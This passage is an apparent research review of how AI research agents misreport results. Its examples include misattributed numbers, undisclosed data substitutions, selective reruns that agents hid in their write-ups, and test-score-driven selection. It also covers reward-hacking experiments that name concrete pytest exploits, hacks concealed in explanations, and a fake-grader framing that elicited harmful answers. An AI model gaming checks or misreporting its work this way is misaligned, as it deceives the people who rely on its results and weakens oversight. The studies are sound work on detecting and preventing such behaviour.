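Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on where unsupported numbers come from. Using the papers and files from *Into the Unknown*, they labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the 135 submissions by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could open other files.

Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Another 158 were traceable, meaning that a file recorded the value for the quantity the paper described. The other 53 were unsupported. For 47 of these (89%), the agent's files contained the value, but for something else. The annotators found no source for the other six. The sample deliberately included many numbers likely to be traceable, and weighting to correct for this lowers the share with a wrong source to 81%.

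The wrong-source numbers fell into recurring patterns. One was a setting reported as a result, like the 0.1000 described earlier. The others were:

| Pattern | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different ablation run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The final fidelity of the baseline |
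| Wrong aggregation | An average error over three seeds | The error for a single seed, or a different type of error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control using raw input | An error of 0.1437 for a version with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

Some of these look like mix-ups. An agent could easily copy the baseline's fidelity into the wrong row. The 1.57 seconds may be a coincidence, because large result files contain so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often this happens by shifting the last decimal digit of real claims by seven, which made the claims false. The files still contained a match for 88% of the shifted values.

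At that rate, if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would still have appeared somewhere in the files. The 47-to-six split is therefore weak evidence that the agents copied real numbers from the wrong place. The individual pairs are better evidence, but the study does not report how many of the 47 fit each pattern. The six numbers missing from the files are not clear cases of fabrication either, because some came from earlier literature.

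### How the provenance checker works

Because finding a value in the files proves little, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also tests whether the value belongs to the right result. The program, which uses no language model, extracts each number from the paper along with its context (the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption). It then searches the agent's result files for entries that round to the same value.

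For each match, the program compares the words around the number with the words that label the entry, including its file path. If C is the set of words from the paper and F is the set from the file, the score is |C ∩ F| / (√|C ∪ F| × √|C|), where C ∩ F is the set of words they share and C ∪ F is the set of words in either. With six words from the paper, four from the file and three in common, C ∪ F has seven words and the score is 3 / (√7 × √6), or about 0.46. Certification requires a score of at least 0.12.

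The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, called decoys. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the program certified it.

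Of the 85 labeled numbers that the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. In the held-out test set, it did not certify 31 numbers, but 19 of those were also traceable. The lack of certification is therefore not evidence that a number is wrong.

The researchers ran the checker on 99 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8–17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was unusual because the benchmark's judge gave it a high integrity score, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria about tracing numbers for each submission, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually met them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that its headline numbers are reliable and many of its others are not, but they treat this as a hypothesis that needs more labeled examples.

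They also list several limits:

- All the data come from one benchmark, and other fields or agents could produce a different mix of errors.
- Both annotators belonged to the research team. They gave the same label to 94% of the 48 numbers they both judged, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules.
- The checker tests where a number came from, not whether the experiment behind it was sound.
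- It could not process many of the largest submissions, which may differ from the rest.

### Explanations that contradict the data

Agents also confabulate when the relevant numbers are in front of them. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a simulator of a light sensor buried in ice and asked them whether the arrival times of photons at the sensor can distinguish muons from electrons. The agents had to choose a statistic that separates the two particles and report their findings. One statistic that works is the share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

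In four of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight by two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent reported a result that held up in the conditions it presented as evidence, but defended it with an explanation or general rule that its own data contradicted.

In one attempt, the instructions included the false statement that electrons produce the higher share of early photons. Claude Opus 4.6 tested this and correctly rejected it. It then chose a different statistic, the spread of arrival times, arguing that the geometry of a muon's path produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. But the spread in its own table was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at the closest distance, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. The model also dismissed the share of early photons as inconsistent in direction, although its table showed a higher share for muons at all three distances.

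In another attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that its preferred statistic reversed at the largest distance, attributed this to scattering, and still called the statistic robust. Lost context cannot explain this case, because the agent reported the contrary result itself.

Three of the five attempts with open-ended instructions contained the same conceptual mistake. The agents measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so a few late arrivals lengthen the duration, and most of the other photons then fall in its early part. The agents read this as evidence that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. Measuring the first nanosecond in the same data shows the opposite.

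These errors seem to come from limited skill in scientific reasoning. When Eulig supplied the right statistic and the physics behind it, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated it correctly in all five attempts and noted that it was unreliable at the largest distance. Without that help, the model produced explanations that sounded like standard physics but did not test them against its tables. Eulig proposes turning each explanation into a prediction for a distance the agent did not use to justify it, then checking the prediction against the data.

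The study shows that the failure occurs, but not how common it is. It covers one simulation, with five attempts for each version of the instructions given to Claude Opus 4.6. Eulig alone classified the results. All the models had been through post-training, so the study cannot rule out a learned preference for confident conclusions.

### Poor records or a habit of not checking

Alfaqeeh and colleagues see misattribution as a record-keeping failure. They recommend that agents save results under descriptive labels and insert numbers into papers automatically. They also note that human researchers often make mistakes when reporting statistics. A program that rechecked the arithmetic in psychology papers found at least one inconsistency in about half of them.

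But training could also produce poor record-keeping. Looking up a number takes extra steps, and an agent whose training never rewarded those steps could have learned to skip them. Its papers would contain the same kind of misattributed numbers as papers by an agent that had lost track of its results.

One result shows that limited skill is part of the problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages and candidate entries that the annotators saw and asked it to label each number. Although it had no paper to finish and no reason to prefer a favorable answer, it accepted 19 of the 47 wrong-source numbers as traceable. It did not accept the other 28, so a similar check before submission might have caught more than half of these errors. Limited skill doesn't explain why the agents left those 28 in their papers.

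If agents misreport because early results have dropped out of their context, longer runs should produce worse papers. They did across all 135 submissions, but the relationship disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and the task. This is only weak evidence against lost context as the main cause, because an agent can wait hours for a training job while its context hardly grows.

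The improvement Miyai and colleagues saw with structured summaries also doesn't settle whether limited capability or optimization pressure causes confabulation. The summaries would help an agent that had lost the facts, but they would also help one that had learned not to look them up, because it would no longer need to. A better test would leave the results in a file, tell the agent exactly where the file is, and record whether the agent opens it before writing the number.

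## Weak experiments and selection among many runs

A paper can overclaim even when every number in it matches the right entry in the agent's files. The experiment may be too weak to support the conclusion, or the agent may have run many experiments and reported the one that gave the best result by chance.

### Experiments that shrink along the way

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 runs in which agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning experiments. Their auditing system, ABE-Ralph, turns the original paper into a contract that lists the required model components, data, baselines, metrics and computing budget. After each run, it compares the agent's scores with the published ones, judges whether the code and logs follow the paper's logic, and searches the code for the required components.

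Thirteen runs passed all three checks. The other 17 had at least one of five faults:

| Fault | Runs (of 30) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early but claimed full validation | 16 | The agent tested one of three required settings of an image generator and skipped the baselines |
| Changed the protocol without saying so | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a summarization model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version |
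| Replaced the core method | 5 | The text generator in a question-answering system failed, so the agent looked up exact matches instead |
| Ran at too small a scale, which reversed the conclusion | 4 | Simple networks beat U-Net, the image model that the original paper showed to be better |
| Saved correct results under the wrong labels | 2 | A search model's scores were right, but the checker could not find them |

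The mislabeled results are not overclaims. Yu and colleagues define the largest category by a false claim of full validation. But they also say it occurs when a run hits a memory or time limit, so some of the 16 may simply be unfinished.

A routine fix for a memory limit can lead to an inflated claim. If the graphics processor (GPU) runs out of memory, the agent can process fewer images at a time and combine the updates, which leaves the experiment essentially unchanged. It can also shrink the images from 256×256 pixels to 64×64, but that makes it a different experiment. Both fixes let the script finish, though ABE-Ralph allows only the smaller batches. If the agent shrinks the images and the paper still gives the original size, the accuracy in the table is a real result from an experiment the paper doesn't describe.

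Comparing scores with the published ones did little to prevent such problems. When Yu and colleagues removed that check, the runs' average quality score fell by only 0.7 points, compared with 5.5 points when they removed the check on the logic of the code and logs. The question-answering system built on exact matches shows why, since it reached the expected scores without any training.

The reversed conclusions look more like weak experimental design than an attempt to please, because an agent that wanted its reproduction to look successful would have little reason to report that U-Net lost. The undisclosed changes are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the same specifications in its instructions, and it still often bypassed parts of a network or lowered the image resolution to make a script finish, so ignorance of the requirements is a poor explanation.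 They conclude that agents aim for code that runs rather than scientific accuracy, but they did not compare models with different training.

Weak experiments can also make an agent give up a good idea. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is the researchers' own account of the two case studies described earlier, in which a coordinating agent caught invented results. The agents proposed directions that expert reviewers found impressive, then quickly dropped them after tests on low-quality or synthetic data. Both runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent, so the agents weren't short of money.

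### A separate test for each pitfall

Finished projects don't show what an agent would have done in other circumstances. To find out, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) gave two systems specific opportunities to mislead: Agent Laboratory, which researches a question the user supplies, and the later version of the AI Scientist. Both ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

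The researchers invented a classification task so that the models could not have memorized answers from the web. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

To check for leaked test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly then scores about 80% or 70%, because it gets every flipped item wrong. A much higher score means the system either used the test labels or didn't use the real test set.

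Neither system looked at the test labels in any of its 20 runs. But Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one run and scored 71.0%, when even a perfect classifier could score only 70% on the real test set. In another run, it created a synthetic dataset, giving speed as the reason in its logs. It disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist used a subset or created its own data in five runs. Three of these scored 100% and a fourth scored 97.5%, far above the limit for the real test set. It sometimes left the switch out of its papers.

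Luo and colleagues attribute the AI Scientist's behavior to internal feedback that appears to favor quick routes to high scores, but did not test this by changing the feedback. Agent Laboratory did not always inflate weak results. In seven of its 20 runs, it reported a test accuracy below 54%, barely better than guessing between two equally common labels.

To test whether the systems would pick flattering metrics, the researchers created two equally valid versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to items with many different shapes, and the other to items with many different colors. The researchers could lower either metric relative to the other by flipping the labels on particular items. A system could then make its results look better by reporting only the higher metric.

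The researchers found no evidence that the agents picked whichever metric made their results look better. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering choice. When the color metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist also often reported both, but sometimes substituted a metric that wasn't in the instructions. This is only weak evidence of honesty, at least for Agent Laboratory, because its logs show that it chose the metric while planning, before it had any scores to compare.

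Luo and colleagues offered Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly across the difficulty levels when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. High scores are easier to reach on those datasets, so a paper that uses them can make a method look stronger than it would on a representative set. The experiment shows that seeing the scores changed the choices, but not whether the system chose those datasets because they were easy or because it took high scores as a sign of quality.

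### How luck turns into improvement

Even a well-designed experiment gives slightly different scores when repeated. Changing the random seed, a number that sets details such as the initial weights and the order of the training data, can shift accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point or more.

Suppose a new method and a baseline both have a true accuracy of 80%, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If an agent runs each method once, the new method will lead by at least one point about 8% of the time. With five seeds for each method, its average will lead by at least one point less than 0.1% of the time.

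Selection makes the problem much worse. Suppose the agent tries ten variants of the new method, none of which makes any difference, and reports the best. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score from n independent runs is:

E[best of n] = μ + σ × mₙ

- μ is the true accuracy, 80.0%.
- σ is the standard deviation of the seed noise, 0.5 points.
- mₙ is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

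To find mₙ, let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw falls below z. The largest of n draws falls below z when all n do, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ. The mean of this distribution is mₙ, which is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. The expected best of ten variants is therefore 80.0 + 0.5 × 1.54, or about 80.8%, and the expected best of 100 is about 81.3%.

| Variants tried | Expected best score | Chance of beating one run of an equally good baseline |
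|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 75% |
| 10 | 80.8% | 91% |
| 100 | 81.3% | 99% |

The last column doesn't depend on the size of the noise. With ten runs of the new method and one of the baseline, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new method wins ten times out of 11.

Giving the baseline the same number of tries removes the expected gap, because the best of ten baseline runs also has an expected score of 80.8%. One method will still come out ahead by luck in any single comparison, but it is equally likely to be either one. Averaging each variant over three seeds helps less. The noise in each average falls to 0.29 points, but the expected best of ten is still 80.4%. Rerunning the winner on new seeds brings its expected score back to 80.0%, because those seeds weren't used to select it.

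In practice, some variants really are better than others. If the variants' true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points around 80.0%, the expected best score among ten is about 81.1%. The expected true accuracy of the winning variant is about 80.5%, so about half of the apparent gain is real.

A poorly tuned baseline creates the same kind of imbalance. Tuning means trying different settings and keeping the best, so a method tuned more than its baseline has both better settings and more chances of a lucky result.

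Current agents can recognize this noise. The company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a model and gave them an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself. In 42, it also found that repeating a run with the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPU calculations aren't fully deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so some agents began comparing training recipes on a shared seed to detect smaller differences. The runs in which agents measured the noise were mostly among the best performers. This fits the capability explanation, since weaker agents may not think to check. But it also means an agent may report a lucky run despite knowing how to test for luck.

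### Choosing by test score

New seeds don't remove every advantage that comes from selection. If the agent chose a variant by its test score, the variant may suit those particular test items, and it will keep that advantage in every rerun on them. The usual safeguard is to make all choices on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end. Bespoke Labs, a company that evaluates agents, reports gains that didn't carry over to hidden test data.

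Both systems that Luo and colleagues studied let test scores influence which experiment is selected. Agent Laboratory gives each completed experiment a score from 0 to 1, based on its plan, code and results, and builds on the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist compares several candidate experiments at once and picks one to develop further or report.

The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects. In each set, the candidates had the same ranking on the training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

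| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original | AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores almost half the time, after never picking it before. A selection step that ignored test scores would have chosen mostly the same candidates both times. The distortion is probably smaller in ordinary projects, because a method that does well on validation data usually does well on test data too. The experiment also measured only which candidate was picked, not how many points this adds to the score in the paper.

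Readers can rarely see this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor a set of projects, half of which used results chosen by test score. The auditor detected 32% of these cases from the paper alone and raised false alarms on 25% of the other projects. It detected 67% when it also had the logs and code, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

Human reviewers sometimes suspect selection anyway. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* quotes David Africa, a reviewer in the two case studies of open-ended research, who thought the results clearly came from "post hoc choices". The agents also assessed their drafts with several automated tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one, and cited it in their final reports. Picking the most favorable of several assessments inflates an apparent result for the same reason that picking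 the best of several runs does.

### Reruns in InnovationEval

The research organization Epoch AI documented a case in which the agents set up the extra runs themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The recent paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access.

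Both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating almost identical training runs. Each repetition gave them another chance at a high score, even if the technique did nothing. Both recognized in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all.

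When Owen and Bye excluded gains from reruns, Fable 5's technique showed no improvement. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that the evaluators accepted as within the task achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. The drop from 35% to 15% is therefore partly due to slower training, not just luck.

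Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents had drawn on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, later achieved the highest score by reimplementing part of SDPO. The score was real, but the model did not mention SDPO or say that its method came from existing work, which falsely implied that the method was new.

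Judging from the transcripts, ignorance is a poor explanation for the reruns. Owen and Bye consider reward hacking likely, but they say it is unclear how much the behavior reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The agents' task was also to beat the baseline score, which could encourage reruns regardless of what the model had learned in training. The evidence comes from only two agents working on a single task.

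Repeating an experiment can show whether a result was luck, but not whether it was achieved within the rules. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Fable's attempts to train an image classifier as fast as possible. The investigators ran its solution 200 times, which averages out the noise. They still needed an audit to separate legitimate speedups from changes that exploited the wording of the task, because such exploits give the same advantage on every run.

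### Weak baselines in human papers

Human researchers also publish unfair comparisons, and a language model could learn to do the same by imitating their papers. A weak baseline in an agent's paper is therefore not in itself a sign of reinforcement learning. Most papers in the graph machine-learning project described earlier reported worse results for at least one method than another paper had already shown. When that method is the baseline, the new method looks better than it should. Researchers may lack the time or skill to tune someone else's method, and they have an incentive not to, because a clear improvement is easier to publish.

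ABE-Ralph's categories include skipped baselines but not poorly tuned ones, so its counts don't show whether agents tune baselines better or worse than people do. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, researchers made a broader comparison by having 936 agents each lead a study, mostly on AI topics, and comparing the results blind with recent human preprints. The agents' studies scored higher for experimental rigor and for how well their claims matched the evidence.

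However, those scores may not reflect weaknesses in the experiments. The same researchers found that agents overlooked errors in experimental code when evaluation relied on the paper's text alone. Running the code revealed flaws that AI reviewers had missed. The researchers expect stronger models to make fewer coding and execution errors.

### Optimization pressure from the search

Selection among runs is hard to classify under either explanation of overclaiming. A model could propose variants at random and record every score accurately. If the scaffold tries 100 variants, each with a true accuracy of 80.0%, and passes only the best result to the writing stage, the paper will report an accuracy of about 81.3%.

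The model can produce this inflated claim without having learned to game scores. The scaffold's search creates the optimization pressure by keeping the highest-scoring result, whether the score came from a better method or a lucky seed. Reinforcement learning also favors high-scoring attempts, but unlike the search, it changes the model's weights, so the effect carries over to later tasks.

Switching to an equally skilled model that had never had outcome-based reinforcement learning would therefore not remove this inflation, and a more skilled model might not either. If the model writes and debugs code faster, the scaffold can try more variants in the same time, which raises the expected best score. Greater skill helps if the model uses it to give the baseline the same number of tries, rerun the best variant or report how many variants it tested. But the writing model can't report the other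 99 runs if the scaffold never passes them on.

The InnovationEval agents knew about their extra runs, so the scaffold cannot explain why they reported so little about those runs. The developers of the systems that Luo and colleagues tested could remove one source of inflated results by hiding test scores from the selection step, without retraining.

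## How rewards on outcomes can teach misreporting

Optimization pressure from training has a longer-lasting effect than pressure from a scaffold's search. A false report that passes a check during reinforcement learning can make false reports more likely on later tasks. Researchers have tested this by changing the training, but mostly on coding problems and short questions.

### What the update strengthens

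Suppose the model from the crashed-baseline example is trained on that task, and a program passes any submission with a complete results table. The model makes eight attempts. In six, it leaves the baseline's cell empty and explains that the run crashed. In one, it fixes the code and reports a real score. In one, it enters 81.3% without running the baseline. The submissions with the real and invented scores both pass and receive a reward of 1, while the six that honestly report the crash receive 0.

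A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of its group, which here is 0.25. Each attempt then changes the model's weights in proportion to:

(R − R̄) × ∇ log π(attempt)

- R is the attempt's reward and R̄ is the group's average reward.
- π(attempt) is the probability that the model gives to the whole attempt.
- ∇ log π(attempt) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest.

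The multiplier is +0.75 for the two attempts that passed and −0.25 for the six that failed. It applies to every token in an attempt, because the probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The update therefore makes the invented 81.3% more likely, with the same multiplier as the repair, and makes the sentence admitting the crash less likely.

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes this as a compression problem. A checker reduces many kinds of behavior to one score, and training tends to favor whichever kind is easiest to produce. Many training methods also penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point, but this penalty slows both good and bad changes.

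### A toy model of the pressure

The following model is only an illustration. On each attempt, the AI either games the check or works honestly, and it admits failure if honest work doesn't succeed.

- t is the probability that it games the check.
- g is the probability that gaming passes.
- p is the probability that honest work passes.

A pass earns 1, and a failure earns 0 whether or not the AI admits it. The expected reward is tg + (1 − t)p. Training acts on the log-odds of gaming, ln(t/(1 − t)). A small increase in the log-odds raises t by t(1 − t) times as much, so the average push on the log-odds is:

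t(1 − t)(g − p)

With g = 0.6, the push changes sign when honest work passes 60% of the time:

| Honest work passes (p) | g − p | Push when t = 1% | Push when t = 10% | Push when t = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.3 | −0.003 | −0.027 | −0.075 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.5 | +0.005 | +0.045 | +0.125 |

At p = 0.9, training discourages gaming even though the check can't detect it, because honest work passes more often. At p = 0.1, training with the same check teaches the AI to game. The pressure to game is therefore strongest where skill is weakest. This connects the two explanations of overclaiming, because limited capability makes misreporting the better way to earn reward.

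As a model becomes more skilled, the pressure on a given task weakens, but the overall pressure may not. If all eight attempts pass, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore have a reason to replace easy tasks with harder ones, on which p is low again.

The factor t(1 − t) also matters because it is zero when the AI never games the check, so training has nothing to strengthen. If the AI games the check occasionally, for any reason, training can amplify the behavior. The first instances can come from confabulation. If the model guesses a number for an empty cell and the guess passes the check, the next update makes such guesses more common.

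Raising t takes much more training when it starts low. With p = 0.1, g = 0.6 and a fixed step size, reaching 50% takes about eight times as much training from 1% as from 10%, and about 76 times as much from 0.1% as from 10%.

### Penalties and credit for admitting failure

Now suppose an auditor detects gaming with probability d, and detected gaming earns −c regardless of the check. The push becomes:

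t(1 − t)[(1 − d)g − dc − p]

Training discourages gaming when d, the share of gaming the auditor catches, is greater than (g − p)/(g + c), where c is the penalty for being caught. With g = 0.6 and p = 0.1, withholding the reward without a further penalty (c = 0) works only if the auditor catches more than 83% of gaming. A penalty as large as the reward for passing (c = 1) lowers the threshold to 31%.

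False alarms raise it again, because they punish honest work. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested had a detection rate of 32% from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, and a false alarm rate of about 25%. If these rates applied here, with c = 1, honest work would earn −0.18 on average under either audit. Gaming would earn 0.09 under the paper-only audit and −0.47 under the audit with logs and code, so only the latter would push the AI towards honesty.

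A penalty also leaves the reward for undetected gaming in place. If the auditor catches half of all crude fabrications but only 5% of subtle ones, the average reward is −0.2 for crude fabrication and 0.52 for subtle fabrication. Training would then replace crude fabrication with subtle fabrication.

Another option is to reward the agent for admitting failure. If admitting failure earns a, honest work earns an average of p + (1 − p)a, which exceeds 0.6 at p = 0.1 once a is above about 0.56. But at that value of a, a real attempt would earn only about 0.04 more on average than giving up immediately.

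### Training against a check that can be fooled

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models on 1,461 difficult programming problems. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The reward came from a lenient evaluator that ran the model's code with pytest, a standard testing tool, and also loaded any other files the model had written. This left room for three known hacks:

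- The code can end the test process with a success signal before any test fails.
- It can return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.
- It can add a configuration file that changes failed tests to passes in the test report.

The researchers also ran each solution through a strict evaluator, whose result did not affect the reward. This evaluator called the solution in a separate process and compared the output with the expected answer as text. The researchers counted a solution as a hack only if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the lenient evaluator and failed the strict one. A manual check of 400 solutions labeled as hacks confirmed that all of them were hacks.

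In one version of the experiment, the system prompt described the hacks. Over 500 training steps, all four models' pass rates rose under the lenient evaluator but stayed near zero under the strict one. This corresponds to the toy model with p close to 0, where almost any successful hack increases expected reward. Telling the models not to hack delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it.

In the other version, the models first trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks and called them misaligned, and the prompt didn't mention hacking. All four models still learned to use the hacks. The two Qwen models also learned to hard-code expected answers, which the strict evaluator accepted as correct.

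This setup follows *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that used production coding environments. According to Hu and colleagues, the study showed that reinforcement learning can lead a model to produce hacks based on what it already knows about its test environment. It also found misaligned reasoning followed by final responses that looked safe.

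For research papers, what the models wrote about their hacks matters as much as the hacks themselves. Each model had to explain its reasoning before giving its code. The reward checked whether the explanation had the right format, but not whether it was true. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then labeled whether the explanations for confirmed hacks acknowledged them openly:

| Model | Acknowledged: neutral prompt describing hacks | Acknowledged: prompt forbidding hacks | Acknowledged: documents only |
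|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.7% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0% | 88.6% | 0.0% |

The remaining explanations either left out the hack or presented it as legitimate. Forbidding hacks made every model less likely to acknowledge them openly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B changed the most, from admitting almost every hack to admitting none. This may be because a model that calls its plan a forbidden hack is more likely to abandon it, so the attempts that pass are mostly those with a misleading explanation. Training could then strengthen the false explanation along with the hack, even though no part of the reward was for concealment.

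Ignorance doesn't explain Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's misleading descriptions, because after training it still identified all three mechanisms as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when the questions were about its own use of them, it often answered that they prevented reward hacking. The results for the other models are harder to interpret. Since training didn't reward accurate explanations, an explanation could also have stopped matching the code without any tendency to conceal.

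### The same training with protected tests

Some of the change might come from reinforcement learning on code in general, rather than from checks that a model can fool. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports a comparison that bears on this. The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution, whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained the original model and two of these versions on coding tasks with tests that could be gamed. This training ran for 50 steps, each with 40 tasks and eight attempts per task.

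The coding tasks used to measure hacking had tests that contradicted the task description, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions told the model to stop and point out the contradiction. On about 200 short programming tasks, the original gpt-oss-20b hacked 3% of the time before training and 38% afterwards. On a second set, based on bugs in real software projects, its hacking rate rose only slightly.

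The rule against gaming evaluations didn't prevent this, since the two versions trained on a constitution also learned to hack. Including more practice at following the constitution in the training didn't reduce hacking on these coding tasks, but that practice involved answering single questions rather than carrying out long coding tasks.

The researchers also trained both versions on bug-fixing tasks with protected tests. A program restored the original test files before grading, so editing them could not affect the grade. In the table, the hacking results come from the short programming tasks, and the lying results come from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models state things they believe to be false.

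| Version and measure | Before | After training with gameable tests | After training with protected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules, hacking | 0.5% | 52% | 0.5% |
| Value-grounded rules, hacking | below 6.4% | 13% | 6.4% |
| Assigned rules, lying | 18.6% | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Value-grounded rules, lying | 18.2% | 20.0% | 22.7% |

The stated reason for "assigned rules" was the constitution's own authority, while "value-grounded rules" were derived from a broader value. This distinction may not explain the difference between 52% and 13%, since Khursheed and colleagues found that the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

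The hacking results support the optimization explanation, because hacking rose most clearly when the tests could be gamed. Lying rose after training with either gameable or protected tests, and in one version it rose more with protected tests. Small differences between the two kinds of training mean little, because the researchers ran the protected training only once for each version and the two kinds used different tasks. But lying is closer to overclaiming in a paper than editing a test file is, and the table contains no clear evidence that gameable tests caused the rise in lying.

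Some effects of the constitution survived. The versions trained on a constitution still hacked about half as often as the original model on single-turn writing tasks that stated an exploitable grading rule, such as one that counted the solutions in a troubleshooting guide. But their hacks were sometimes harder to catch. Without access to the reasoning, the smallest monitoring model caught 61% of their hacks on the short programming tasks, compared with 86% of the original model's.

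### Where the first hacks come from

In the toy model, training can't amplify gaming that never occurs. Hu and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained some models on the documents about the test environment without reinforcement learning, and others with reinforcement learning but without the documents. Both kinds rarely produced submissions that passed even the lenient evaluator. Knowing about the hacks wasn't enough to make the models use them, and without that knowledge, reinforcement learning had little to reinforce.

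In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The model already gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests, and after 60 steps the rate was 82%. In versions trained on a constitution, the reasoning often included arguments that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". By the end of a longer run, such reasoning preceded 92% of these versions' harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

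But a low starting rate did not offer much protection. The researchers replaced the math rewrite with an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to test requests with this opening. After 150 training steps, it answered 96% of them harmfully. The reward gave partial credit for partly helpful answers, so training may have reached the full behavior in stages. Papers are usually graded on a scale too, so a research agent could in principle learn to exaggerate in the same gradual way.

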